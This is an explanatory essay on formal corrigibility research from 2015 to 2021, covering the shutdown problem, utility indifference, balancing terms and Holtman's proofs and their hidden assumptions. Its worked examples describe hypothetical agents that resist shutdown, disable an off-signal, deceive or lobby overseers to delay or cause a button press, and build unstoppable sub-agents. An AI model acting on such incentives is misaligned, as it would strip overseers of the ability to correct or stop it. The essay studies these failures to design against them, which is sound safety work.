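# What the corrigibility proofs of 2017–2021 assume

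## The shutdown problem and the defects left open in 2015

Corrigibility is the property of an artificial agent that does not resist when authorised people shut it down or change its goals. The term comes from a short workshop paper, *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). Three of its four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released a first version on 18 October 2014 with a blog post, *New paper* (2014). The fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Corrigibility* studies one small case, the shutdown problem, which is how to write a goal under which an agent works normally and leaves its shutdown button alone until someone presses it, then shuts down. The paper lists five requirements and proves that the best construction its authors knew does not meet them all. Between 2017 and 2021 further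 papers, above all those of the independent researcher Koen Holtman, offered constructions with proofs that the agent accepts shutdown or a change of goals. The value of those proofs depends on how they deal with the defects left open in 2015.

### Why a goal-directed agent has a reason to resist

An expected-utility maximiser assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and predicts how likely each outcome is after each available action. It then takes the action with the highest average utility. Such an agent can oppose an off-switch without having a survival instinct. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of an agent that makes paperclips. The agent will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off, so any option that lowers the chance of a switch-off scores higher. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*,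 quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code does not solve the problem, because an agent that can edit its own code has the same reason to delete the routine.

The later proofs use the language of Markov decision processes, which a small example can introduce. Hudson describes a robot on a grid that must reach a target tile. The direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown signal, and elsewhere on the grid is a button that disables the signal. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, whether the signal still works, whether the robot is still running. An *action* is a move. The *world model* consists of the probabilities the agent uses to predict which state follows each action. A *reward function* R attaches a number to each step,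 here 10 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward n steps from now counts γⁿ times its size. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *value function* V gives the total discounted reward the agent expects from a state onward, and an *optimal policy* makes that total as large as possible everywhere. Under an optimal policy, the value of a state s satisfies

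V(s) = max over actions a of E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the world model's predictions.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose γ is 0.9, the direct path takes three moves, and the risky tile stops the robot half the time. The reward of 10 arrives on the third move, so it is discounted to 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and the risk of shutdown halves the direct path's value to 4.05. The detour past the disabling button takes two more moves, but the robot is certain to arrive, so the detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56. The optimal policy therefore disables the signal. It would leave the signal alone only if the chance of a shutdown were below 19%, because the two extra moves would then reduce the expected reward more than the risk of shutdown would.

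Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates the opposite problem, an incentive to seek shutdown. If the reward for a shutdown is 20, a robot that has crossed the risky tile unharmed does better by stepping off and on the tile until the signal comes (worth about 15.1) than by continuing to the target (worth 10).

How far this reasoning extends to AI systems in general is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual argument doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown on balance. Staying in operation may help with one goal, but an agent may have many, including respect for human preferences, and the conclusion requires assumptions about their content and weight. This is a fair objection to predictions about most future systems, but it matters less for the proofs. They concern an agent whose programmers may have written the wrong goal, and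 they address whether some construction removes the incentive to resist shutdown whatever that goal is.

### The three-step model and the five desiderata

Soares and colleagues used a smaller model than the grid. The agent takes an action a1 from a finite set, makes one observation o, and then takes a second action a2. From o it learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and possibly other things. A utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole sequence, with no discounting. The agent knows the probability of each observation after each first action. It picks a1 to maximise expected U, taking into account how it will choose a2, and after seeing o it picks a2 to maximise U.

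The programmers bring two utility functions. The normal goal, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
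4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

The list is narrower than the informal description earlier in the same paper, which also requires a corrigible agent not to deceive its programmers and to tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compared the algorithms proposed up to then, including Holtman's 2020 design, with the informal description and found none that met all of it. Thorstad drops the third of the five items on the list, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

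Soares and colleagues treated shutdown as a crude form of correction that was simple enough to formalise. They did not expect anyone to attach a literal button to a machine. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a later retrospective from the MIRI side on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls even the name regrettable, because the underlying question was how an agent can take one more yes-or-no answer from humans into its preferences without tampering with the answer.

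The obvious combination is to score the agent by U_N if there is no press and by U_S if there is one. Soares and colleagues proved that this can give the agent an incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, a completed shutdown is worth c, and the programmers will press with probability one half. Suppose also that the agent could deceive them, which would lower the value of normal operation to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. Honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the agent deceives whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead alarm them, with the same loss to normal operation, and raise the chance of a press to 90%, it would do so whenever c is above 10.25. Between these thresholds, the agent has no incentive to do either. But the gap shrinks as manipulation interferes less with normal operation, and if it doesn't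 interfere at all, only c = 10 removes both incentives. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later proved similar theorems for a broader class of agents, showing that under innocuous-looking conditions they will often try to prevent or cause the press even when this means sacrificing something else they value.

The programmers could set c to exactly the right number in a model this simple, but in a longer-running agent that number changes over time. Such an agent has more to lose from a shutdown after winning a lottery, and less after a setback.

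### Utility indifference

Armstrong had already proposed a compensation that changes with the agent's expected utility. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI wired to explosives, where a random physical event X, ideally a quantum measurement, determines whether a detonation signal gets through. In the worlds where the charge goes off, Armstrong corrects the AI's utility by subtracting the utility it could expect there and adding what it could expect in the worlds with the same history up to X where the charge fails. The AI then expects the same total either way, so it has no reason to spend effort on the detonator. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), a companion to the 2015 paper, extended the method from destruction to a change of goals.

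Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three steps:

U = U_N if there is no press,

U = U_S + f(a1) if there is a press,

with the balancing term

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected under the normal goal had nobody pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects under the shutdown goal. Because f depends only on a1, it is a constant by the time the agent chooses a2 after a press. Adding a constant to every option changes no choice, so the agent then maximises U_S, which meets desideratum 1. The dependence on a1 alone also keeps the definition from being circular, even though the expectations depend on what the agent will do, which depends on U, which contains f.

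What the agent does before the press follows in three lines. Write q for the probability of a press after a1. Then

E[U; a1] = (1 − q) · E[U_N | no press; a1] + q · ( E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1) )

= (1 − q) · E[U_N | no press; a1] + q · E[U_N | no press; a1]

= E[U_N | no press; a1].

The probability q has dropped out, and so has U_S. The agent ranks first actions by one quantity, the utility it expects under its normal goal *given that no press occurs*. It will not give up any of that quantity to make a press likelier or less likely, and the deception and the false alarm of the earlier example both stop paying. (The formula does need a non-zero chance of there being no press. Armstrong's 2010 report warns of this case, in which the correction becomes zero divided by zero, and it is one reason he preferred a quantum event.)

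This is an achievement, but it does not solve desiderata 2, 3 and 5 together, because it drops two things and keeps one condition.

### What the construction gets wrong

Since U_S no longer affects the choice of a1, the agent will not give up any normal value to keep its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine it running a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. With a little extra programming time, it could make the machines halt on a shutdown command. Suppose the version that halts is worth 9.99 under U_N and 0 under U_S. The version that does not halt is worth 10 under U_N and −1,000 under U_S, because machines that keep running after a press are a disaster. For the second version the balancing term is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so after a press the agent expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. For the first it expects 9.99. Because the balancing term cancels the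 whole loss, the agent writes the software that cannot be stopped. Theorem 6 of the paper states the general result that the agent prefers the action with the higher normal value, however small the gain and however large the loss under U_S. The same holds when it copies itself or rewrites its own code, so desideratum 4 fails completely.

Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S, which turns damage to the shutdown goal into a larger bonus. Carey and Everitt add that such an agent need not maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or ensure that the instructions it receives are correct. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version avoids this particular failure but produces an agent that takes bad gambles. Armstrong was less sure. His companion paper lists neglect of the updating machinery and sub-agents that lack it as open problems with indifference,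 which "a small tweak" might fix.

The condition "given that no press occurs" does its own damage, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example a coin toss is worth 10 utils (units of utility) under U_N if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent's observation covers both the coin and the button. It has two options. It can simply watch, in which case the press has nothing to do with the coin; among the cases without a press half are heads, and the option scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Now every case without a press is a case of heads, and the option scores 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent builds the arm. (A later sentence in the paper has the arm pressing on heads, evidently a slip.)

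The coin is no more likely to land heads than before, but the agent is now compensated for tails. After tails the arm presses the button, and the agent collects a balancing term computed from the no-press cases, all of which are now lucky ones. It expects 10 in a situation otherwise worth 0. The distortion grows as the good outcome becomes less likely. An agent could stake everything on a one-in-a-million success, arrange its own shutdown in all other cases, and value the plan as if success were certain. If it cannot reach the button, it can commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck so that the programmers press the button, which violates desideratum 3. If the programmers tend to press the button after events that U_N rates as very good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers, which violates desideratum 2. Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional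 probabilities with counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and left the attempt to others.

Years earlier, a reader had raised nearly the same objection in the comments on Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. The reader suggested that an agent could buy a lottery ticket, arrange to die if it lost, and count on the compensation. Armstrong answered that his correction compares only worlds with the same history up to the quantum event. By then the ticket has lost in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing, and the reader conceded. The 2015 formula lacks that protection because the agent sees the coin and the button in a single observation, and one balancing term, fixed by a1, covers heads and tails together.

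Armstrong's restriction leaves a more general oddity, which he accepted in the same discussion. An indifferent agent acts as though the event it is indifferent to could not happen. Its beliefs are accurate, including the probability it assigns to a button press, but its plans ignore that probability. Theorem 5 of the 2015 paper shows that it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if convinced that nobody will press the button.

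In an example from Armstrong's companion paper, an agent can gain 5 for its present goal now or 6 by waiting, and it knows that its goal will change before the wait is over. It waits, but by the time it could collect the 6 it no longer cares about the old goal, which gains nothing. Armstrong calls the readiness to sacrifice future value for a small present gain "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, but grants that it may still be undesirable. As a result, a machine on a building site has no reason to leave its work in a condition that would be safe to abandon.

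Indifference also applies only to the event specified in the formula. Another commenter pointed out that an AI indifferent to the explosives would still avoid alarming the person at the detonator, who might have other ways to stop it.

All of this assumes that U_S has already been specified, which "Corrigibility" calls unrealistic. For a program on one computer that has had little contact with the world, shutting down might mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. It is unclear what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Halting every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished work would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. If the agent is instructed to dispose of dangerous materials first, it might satisfy the wording in a way nobody intended. Even a perfect method of switching from U_N to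 U_S would depend on a goal that nobody knows how to write.

Desiderata 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed must take the machinery software that is better by 0.01, but an agent that keeps its successors stoppable must sometimes decline it. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort the agent should put into preserving shutdown. They reject "at all costs", because such an agent might use enormous resources rechecking that it can still shut down. The word "otherwise" in desideratum 5 therefore needs a limit on how much U_N the agent should give up to preserve shutdown, and the 2015 paper does not set one.

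*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function meets all five desiderata across a certain class of decision problems. In every problem in that class, the agent can take an action that replaces all its future rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The theorem is therefore largely about tampering with rewards, and it leaves open how much normal performance an agent should give up to stay stoppable.

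The later sections refer to the defects of the 2015 construction by these numbers:

1. The agent will pay nothing, however little is asked, to preserve its shutdown behaviour in itself or in what it builds.
2. It manages the news: it gains by tying the press to bad outcomes and by cutting any tie between the press and good ones.
3. It plans as if the press could not happen, even when it knows that a press is likely.
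4. It needs a finished specification of safe shutdown, U_S, which nobody has.
5. Desiderata 4 and 5 conflict, and nothing in the construction fixes how much normal performance the agent should give up to remain stoppable.

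## What the proofs published between 2017 and 2021 state

The later papers keep the balancing term but compute it differently from the 2015 paper. Each of their main theorems states that an agent with a balancing term chooses the same actions as a simpler agent without one. The simpler agent pursues only the old goal before the change and only the new goal after it. The value of such a theorem for safety depends on how the simpler agent behaves and on the conditions under which the two agents agree.

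### Indifference to events and to a scheduled change

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sorts the existing ideas by three aims and gives five methods for reaching them. The agent makes observations and takes actions for a fixed number of turns, and its reward function scores the complete history at the end. The paper assumes the agent knows the true probabilities of its world.

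An event is *unriggable* if, from any point onward, the agent's policy cannot change its probability. A coin toss that nobody can influence is unriggable, but the pressing of a shutdown button is riggable if the agent can reach the button or talk to the people who press it.

Their example is a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands at the door to people it takes to be over 18, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and judging by looks is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 for asking to see someone's ID, and 1 if a human inspector, who checks one visitor in a hundred, has to correct a wristband. At the bar it earns 1 for each drink served to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink served to someone without. The drinks reward therefore depends on a riggable event, whether the visitor has a wristband, and a robot that maximises the sum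 gives everybody one. That earns 0.99 per visitor, while giving wristbands only to those who look old enough earns about 0.50.

Three of the methods let a reward depend on an event without creating this incentive.

- A *compound reward* pays R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it does not, in proportion to the probability of each. It is safe only if X is unriggable, and then by definition, since no policy can shift the probabilities.
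- A *policy counterfactual* replaces a riggable X with a new event Y: "X would have happened if the agent had followed a certain default policy". Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is unriggable. If the default is to check every ID, Y amounts to "this visitor is an adult", and the robot gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes to be adults.
- A *causal counterfactual* uses two unriggable events, one tied to X and the other to its absence. Neither may be more probable than the event it is tied to would be under the policy least favourable to that event. Each must be statistically independent of the reward it multiplies, and at least one must always remain possible. The theorem is that once X is certain, whatever the agent does, the agent maximises R₁, and once X is ruled out it maximises R₀.

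Pressing a shutdown button would not control an agent that uses the policy counterfactual, because the agent would respond to whether people *would have* pressed the button had it behaved in the default way. The causal counterfactual restores that control. In the example, the robot's drinks reward counts only for visitors whom the inspector checks. Since the robot usually can't tell who they are, it treats every visitor as though they might be checked. The designer has to find suitable events, though, and the paper gives no general method for making a button.

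The method called *effective disbelief* makes an agent behave as if some event Z could never happen. The designer pays a constant c if Z happens and the ordinary reward R if it does not. From any history h the expected total is then

P(Z | h) · c + P(not Z | h) · E[R | h, not Z].

If Z is unriggable, the agent can change only the last factor, so it acts exactly like an R-maximiser that is certain Z is impossible. Planning as if the button could not be pressed was Defect 3 of the 2015 construction, but here it is the intended result. The theorem covers events like the quantum trigger in Armstrong's 2010 design, but not a button that the agent can influence.

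*Seamless transition* is the method closest to the later proofs. An agent should maximise R up to time t, without preparing for the change, and R′ afterwards. Just after t it receives a corrective reward

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most R it could still expect from that point and V(R′) is the R′ that it expects under its own policy. Before t, its expected total is

E[V(R′)] + E[V*(R)] − E[V(R′)] = E[V*(R)],

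so it steers towards the situation from which R could best be pursued. Once it has received C, the amount is a constant and only R′ matters. That is the whole proof that the agent acts optimally for R up to t and optimally for R′ after it. If the wristband robot switches from its door reward to its bar reward in this way, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and then serves whoever is wearing one.

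The designers fix the time of the change, t, in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that can hasten or delay the change, which is the behavior desiderata 2 and 3 address. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the correction is not stable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They don't claim to have achieved corrigibility, but hope that further research will.

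### A button whose timing the agent can influence

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) is about an agent that can influence when the change comes and can also alter its own goal. The paper first appeared in 2019, and the April 2020 version differs mainly in notation.

Its model includes the agent's reward function in the world state. A state is written rx, where r is the reward function currently stored in the agent and x is everything else, including the button and the people around it. The probability that action a leads from rx to a next state sy is p(rx, a, sy). If s differs from r, something has changed the agent's reward function. The agent maximises r, and it evaluates the future by r even if it expects its successor to follow a different reward function.

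The value function therefore needs two arguments. V(q, rx) is the total discounted reward, *as measured by q*, that follows from a state in which the agent *pursues r*. If q and r are the same, this is the ordinary value function.

The reward function of the corrigible agent has three cases:

R(rx, sy) = R′_N(rx, sy) if nobody has pressed the button,

R(rx, sy) = R_S(rx, sy) + f_c(rx) if somebody has just pressed it,

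R(rx, sy) = R_S(rx, sy) if somebody pressed it earlier.

R′_N is the normal reward function R_N plus an optional extra term, which Holtman uses to penalise the loss of equipment that R_S will need. Without that term the two are identical. The balancing term is

f_c(rx) = V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

Both parts start from the world just after the button press. The first is how well the agent would do, measured by R′_N, if R′_N replaced R and the agent carried on as normal, ignoring the button. The second is how well it would do, measured by R_S, if R_S replaced R.

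The 2015 formula starts from the action taken before the press and assumes that no press follows. When Holtman applied it to a simulated world, the agent could often predict the press with certainty, which is the zero-divided-by-zero case Armstrong had warned of. Dropping the assumption but still starting one step before the press caused a different fault, because the action just before the press then enters both halves of the term. In the example below, nine petrol cars, worth 2 each under one goal and −2 under the other, yield an unearned bonus of 36. At high lobbying power, the agent makes the press happen sooner to collect it. With f_c, the last action before the press is already in the past, so neither problem arises.

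### The car factory

The agent in Holtman's running example controls a car factory for 25 time steps. The people initially like petrol cars but later decide against them. If the agent doesn't lobby them, they press a "stop petrol car production" button at the end of step 6. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, do nothing, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining capacity on lobbying to hasten or delay the button press. A petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

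The balancing term takes a few lines to work out. After the press 19 steps remain. An agent that still pursued R_N would build petrol cars, for a reward of 20 per step. An agent that pursued R_S would build electric cars, for 10 per step. Hence

V(R_N, R_N x) = 20 × (1 − 0.9¹⁹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 173.0,

V(R_S, R_S x) = 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 86.5,

f_c ≈ 173.0 − 86.5 = 86.5.

The agent receives the 86.5 once, with its reward for the first step after the button press. This and the 86.5 it expects from electric cars add up to 173.0, which is what it would have expected from petrol cars if nobody had pressed the button.

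Now suppose that one lobbying action in step 6 can postpone the press to the end of step 7. The action costs one petrol car, or 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.2 in discounted reward. Without a balancing term it also brings in 10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.3, because step 7 yields 20 where it would have yielded 10. With the term, step 7 makes no difference to the total, and only the cost is left. The discounted totals, counted from the first step, are these:

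| | No lobbying, press after step 6 | One lobbying action, press after step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the balancing term | 139.7 | 143.8 |
| With the balancing term | 185.6 | 184.5 |

Holtman's simulations vary the agent's lobbying power, which is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the button press. Without the balancing term, and at a power of 0.2, the agent builds petrol cars for five steps, lobbies for one, and builds petrol cars for one more before people press the button, as the table suggests. At 0.5 it lobbies from the first step. At 0.8 people press the button only as the factory's lifetime ends, and at 2 or 5 they never press it. With the term, the agent behaves the same way at every lobbying power shown, from 0.2 to 5. It builds petrol cars for six steps, people press the button on time, and it builds electric cars for the remaining nineteen.

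In this small world, a programmer could get the same result by setting the value of an electric car by hand. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent stops lobbying if a car is worth exactly 2 after the button press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. But the programmer would have to know the right number before switching the agent on. If people settled on it only when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over the number instead. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent calculate the compensation itself at the moment of the press.

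These runs check the definitions. The simulated agent predicts the future by running a copy of the toy world's physics, so it never makes a mistake. The traces therefore cannot show how the construction behaves in an agent that makes mistakes.

### The proof by expansion and substitution

The theorem concerns an agent that settles ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule, and that prefers, among tied actions, one that leaves its reward function untouched. Write π(rx) for the action it chooses in state rx. Holtman proves three equalities, for every x:

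π(Rx) = π(R_S x) if somebody has just pressed the button,

π(Rx) = π(R_S x) if somebody pressed it earlier,

π(Rx) = π(R′_N x) if nobody has pressed it.

The proof uses three conditions:

- **C1, the preservation condition.** In every state, and whichever of R, R′_N and R_S the agent holds, the action it chooses cannot alter the stored reward function. The action must also succeed in blocking anything else in the world that might alter it.
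- **C2.** The reward functions return the same number whichever of the three is stored in the agent.
- **C3, the blindness condition.** The world reacts identically whichever of the three is stored. In symbols, the probability p(rx, a, ry) has one and the same value whether r stands for R, for R′_N or for R_S.

C2 restricts how the designer writes the functions, and all the functions in the paper satisfy it. C1 and C3 also restrict the world in which the agent operates.

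The proof expands the agent's calculation in full. The best action in a state depends on the value of the next states, which depends on the value of the states after those, and so on. The expanded formula may be infinitely long, but it contains only probabilities, rewards, discount factors, sums and maximums. By C1, every branch in which the stored reward function changes has probability zero, so the proof removes it.

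The first case is a state in which somebody pressed the button earlier. From then on, R and R_S give the same rewards. Under C3, each probability for an agent holding R can be replaced with the one for an agent holding R_S, and under C2 the same can be done for each reward. The result matches the expanded formula of the R_S agent symbol for symbol. Since both agents break ties by the same rule, they choose the same action, and the state has the same value for both.

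In the first step after a press, the reward function also pays f_c. That amount depends on the state of the world but not on what the agent does next, so it cannot affect the choice, and the agent again acts as an R_S agent. It does affect the value of the state:

V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + f_c(rx) = V(R′_N, R′_N x).

A state in which somebody has just pressed the button has the same value under R as it would have for an agent that kept pursuing its normal goal.

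The proof of the remaining case, where nobody has pressed the button yet, relies mainly on this equation. It expands the formula along each branch only as far as the first state in which a press has just happened. R equals R′_N up to those states, and at each of them the proof can use the equation to substitute the value that an R′_N agent would assign to the state. The result is the formula an R′_N agent would calculate, in which the future continues past the press as though the button were not connected to anything.

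The paper's introduction states that its agents satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata. The three equalities formalise only desiderata 1 (shut down when told to) and 5 (otherwise pursue the normal goal, here R′_N and not quite R_N). Holtman's support for the other three is not a proof. For desiderata 2 and 3, Holtman relies on R_N containing no incentive of its own to press or block the button, and on physical design that makes either action take a lot of resources. For desideratum 4, which concerns sub-agents, the paper offers simulations and an argument about what advanced agents are likely to want.

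A theorem covers the half of desideratum 4 that concerns the agent's own future self. Suppose that, before any press, the agent can choose between two actions that are identical except that one replaces R_S with a materially different function, meaning one that leads to choices that score lower under R_S. If there is some chance of a press, and the altered agent would still satisfy counterparts of C1 to C3, then the agent prefers the action that leaves R_S unchanged.

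The car factory example shows why. If the altered agent kept building petrol cars after the press, its 19 steps would be worth −173.0 under R_S. The balancing term would still be 86.5, because its second half is calculated for an agent that faithfully pursues R_S. Under the present function, the altered agent would therefore be worth −86.5 at the press, compared with 173.0 for the unaltered one. Damage to the stored goal lowers the agent's value without changing the compensation, whereas in the 2015 construction a worse shutdown increased the compensation.

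An appendix to the paper gives an improved balancing term that does not need C2 or C3. Its two halves describe agents that still have R stored but act on R′_N or R_S, rather than agents that have R′_N or R_S stored, so there is no difference in the stored function for the world to react to. The corresponding equalities then need only a version of the preservation condition. However, they compare the corrigible agent with these hybrids, which are harder to interpret than a plain R_S agent.

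### Repeated changes through an input terminal

The button allows one change, from one goal to another, both written by the programmers before they started the agent. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with an input terminal through which authorised people can send the agent a new reward function as often as they like. A new reward function can close a loophole, give the agent different work or make it switch itself off.

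The agent has reward functions on two levels. People send it a *payload reward function*, which they can replace. The *container reward function* is built in and stays the same for the agent's whole life. It gives the agent the reward that the current payload prescribes, plus a balancing term whenever the payload has changed.

A state in this model has three parts, written ipx. The signal i is the payload reward function now arriving from the terminal, p is the one that arrived a step earlier, and x is the rest of the world, including the people and the physical terminal. The agent needs p only to notice that a change has taken place. If the next state is i′p′x′, the container reward function is

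R_sl(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′) if i = p,

R_sl(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′) + V_[p](ipx) − V_[i](ipx) if i ≠ p.

The subscript sl stands for "safety layer". V_[p] is the value of the state for an agent that pursues the old payload forever, whatever later arrives at the terminal, and V_[i] is the corresponding value for the new payload. Holtman describes calculating V_[p] as simulating a *virtual future* in which the old goal stays in force.

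In the car factory, the people now upload a function that values petrol cars at −2 instead of pressing a button. In the next step, i is the new function and p is the old one, and the agent receives the same 86.5 as before. One step later, i and p are the same again and the term disappears. The simulated traces match those of the button agent, with no lobbying at any of the eight lobbying powers tested, from 0 to 5.

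The first safety property, S1, is that in every state

π_sl(ipx) = π_[i](ipx).

The agent with the safety layer always takes the action that an agent permanently devoted to the current payload would take. S1 has one explicit condition, the *signal condition*, which requires that p′ = i in every possible next state, so that the agent always receives a correct copy of the previous signal. Holtman labels this condition C1, but it differs from the C1 of the 2019 paper.

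The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. The statement carried from one stage to the next is that, by the container function's count, a state is worth V_[p], its value under the *previous* payload. With no steps left everything is worth zero and the statement holds. Suppose it holds for n steps, and consider a state with n + 1. The next state is worth V_[p′] by assumption, and p′ = i by the signal condition, so the agent weighs the future by the current payload i. The two parts of the balancing term are the same for all its actions and drop out of the choice, which gives S1 at this stage. Putting them back gives the value

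V_[i](ipx) + V_[p](ipx) − V_[i](ipx) = V_[p](ipx),

and the statement holds for n + 1 steps as well. To pass from a finite lifetime to an endless one, the proof requires a discount factor below 1 and rewards that stay within some finite bound, since otherwise the totals might not converge.

S1 covers any sequence of updates, including foolish ones. If the people in the example change their minds again and upload the old petrol function, the agent does nothing to stop them and returns to petrol cars. S1 also implies that the agent never plans for an update it knows is coming. The theorem thus proves that defect 3 of the 2015 construction is a property of the design.

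The second safety property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. Holtman formalizes this by splitting the world's probabilities into a factor P^I, which determines the next signal i′, and a factor P^X, which determines the rest of the next state, x′. S2 means that in any given state, the agent takes the same action in two worlds that have the same P^X but different P^I. For example, it acts the same whether an elected committee or a random number generator decides what to upload.

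For this the proof needs the signal condition and also the *isolation condition*, C2 in this paper:

P^X(x′ | i₁p₁x, a) = P^X(x′ | i₂p₂x, a) for all signals i₁, p₁, i₂ and p₂.

The signal inside the agent may affect the rest of the world only through the agent's action. If the signal changed but the action stayed the same, the rest of the world would develop just as before.

S2 follows from S1 and the isolation condition. Given S1, the agent acts like one that pursues the current payload forever, and that payload scores only x and x′. By the isolation condition, the later course of x does not depend on which signals arrive. The probabilities of the possible signals therefore enter the agent's calculation only as their sum, which is 1 in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to act differently whether the signals come from a committee or a random number generator.

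S2 is narrower than its plain-English wording suggests. The signals i and p are the digital copies that the agent processes. The physical terminal and the people who use it belong to x, and S2 does not restrict what the agent may want to do with them. Holtman acknowledges this limit, claiming in the abstract only that the layer will "partially, and sometimes fully" suppress the incentive to manipulate the people. The paper also includes a second factory world where the agent still lobbies at some levels of lobbying power.

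The same paper extends the design to an agent that learns its world model and looks a limited number of steps ahead. In 2021 Holtman obtained equivalent behaviour with an agent that plans in a deliberately altered model of the world.

### Stated conditions and built-in ones

The abstract of the 2019 paper limits its claim to "a large set of non-hostile universes". A universe is hostile if it contains forces strong enough to break the agent's safety features. In Holtman's simplest example, an unstoppable weasel chews through the wiring and scrambles the reward function, and no agent could be corrigible in that universe. The term "non-hostile" corresponds to the preservation condition, but a non-hostile universe can still fall outside the theorems, because the definitions of the agent and its world include several requirements that are missing from the list of conditions.

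| | Armstrong and O'Rourke, seamless transition | Holtman, 2019 | Holtman, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's predictions | Stated: it knows the true probabilities | Built in: one function p is both the world's physics and the agent's forecast | Built in: the same |
| The choice of action | Built in: an exact maximum over a fixed number of turns | Built in: an exact maximum over all possible futures | Built in: the same |
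| The agent's goal | Built in: stored outside the world | Stated: preservation condition | Built in: the container function never changes. Stated: signal condition |
| Effect of the stored goal on the world | Built in: none | Stated: blindness condition, which the improved version drops | Stated: isolation condition, for S2 only |
| The change of goal | Built in: happens at a fixed time | Stated: sensors work correctly. Built in: a press is permanent | Stated: an undamaged terminal sends the last upload |

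The entries on prediction and choice matter most. In both of Holtman's basic models, the agent predicts what will happen using the same function that determines what will happen, so it cannot be wrong about its world. It also always finds the best action, however many futures it has to compare.

These models place most of the compute core, the hardware and software that choose the agent's actions, outside the part of the world that can change. The 2019 paper moves the reward function into that part, where events can alter it, but Holtman notes that the rest of the core stays outside. The discount factor is a constant, and no event in the model can alter the procedure that searches for the best action. The 2020 model also leaves the container reward function outside, so neither S1 nor S2 covers an agent that could rewrite it.

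## A correct model of the world

Holtman's proofs use forecasts in three places. The agent compares actions by their predicted rewards, it computes both halves of the balancing term from predicted futures, and the theorems' conditions concern probabilities, some of which must be exactly zero. In the car factory, the compensation of 86.5 is the difference between two forecasts. Because those forecasts come from the toy world's own physics, people watching the factory would measure the same difference.

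Suppose instead that the agent has learned its model, and wrongly predicts 12 petrol cars per step when the factory can build only 10. It then values the remaining 19 steps of petrol production at 207.6 instead of 173.0, and the balancing term rises from 86.5 to 121.1. After a press, it expects 86.5 from electric cars plus 121.1 from the balancing term, which equals the 207.6 it expects without a press. Given what the factory can really produce, the balancing term is 34.6 too high. The agent still has no reason to hasten the press, because it chooses by its forecasts, and the same error appears on both sides of the comparison. Indifference requires only that the agent use the same model throughout, whether or not that model is right.

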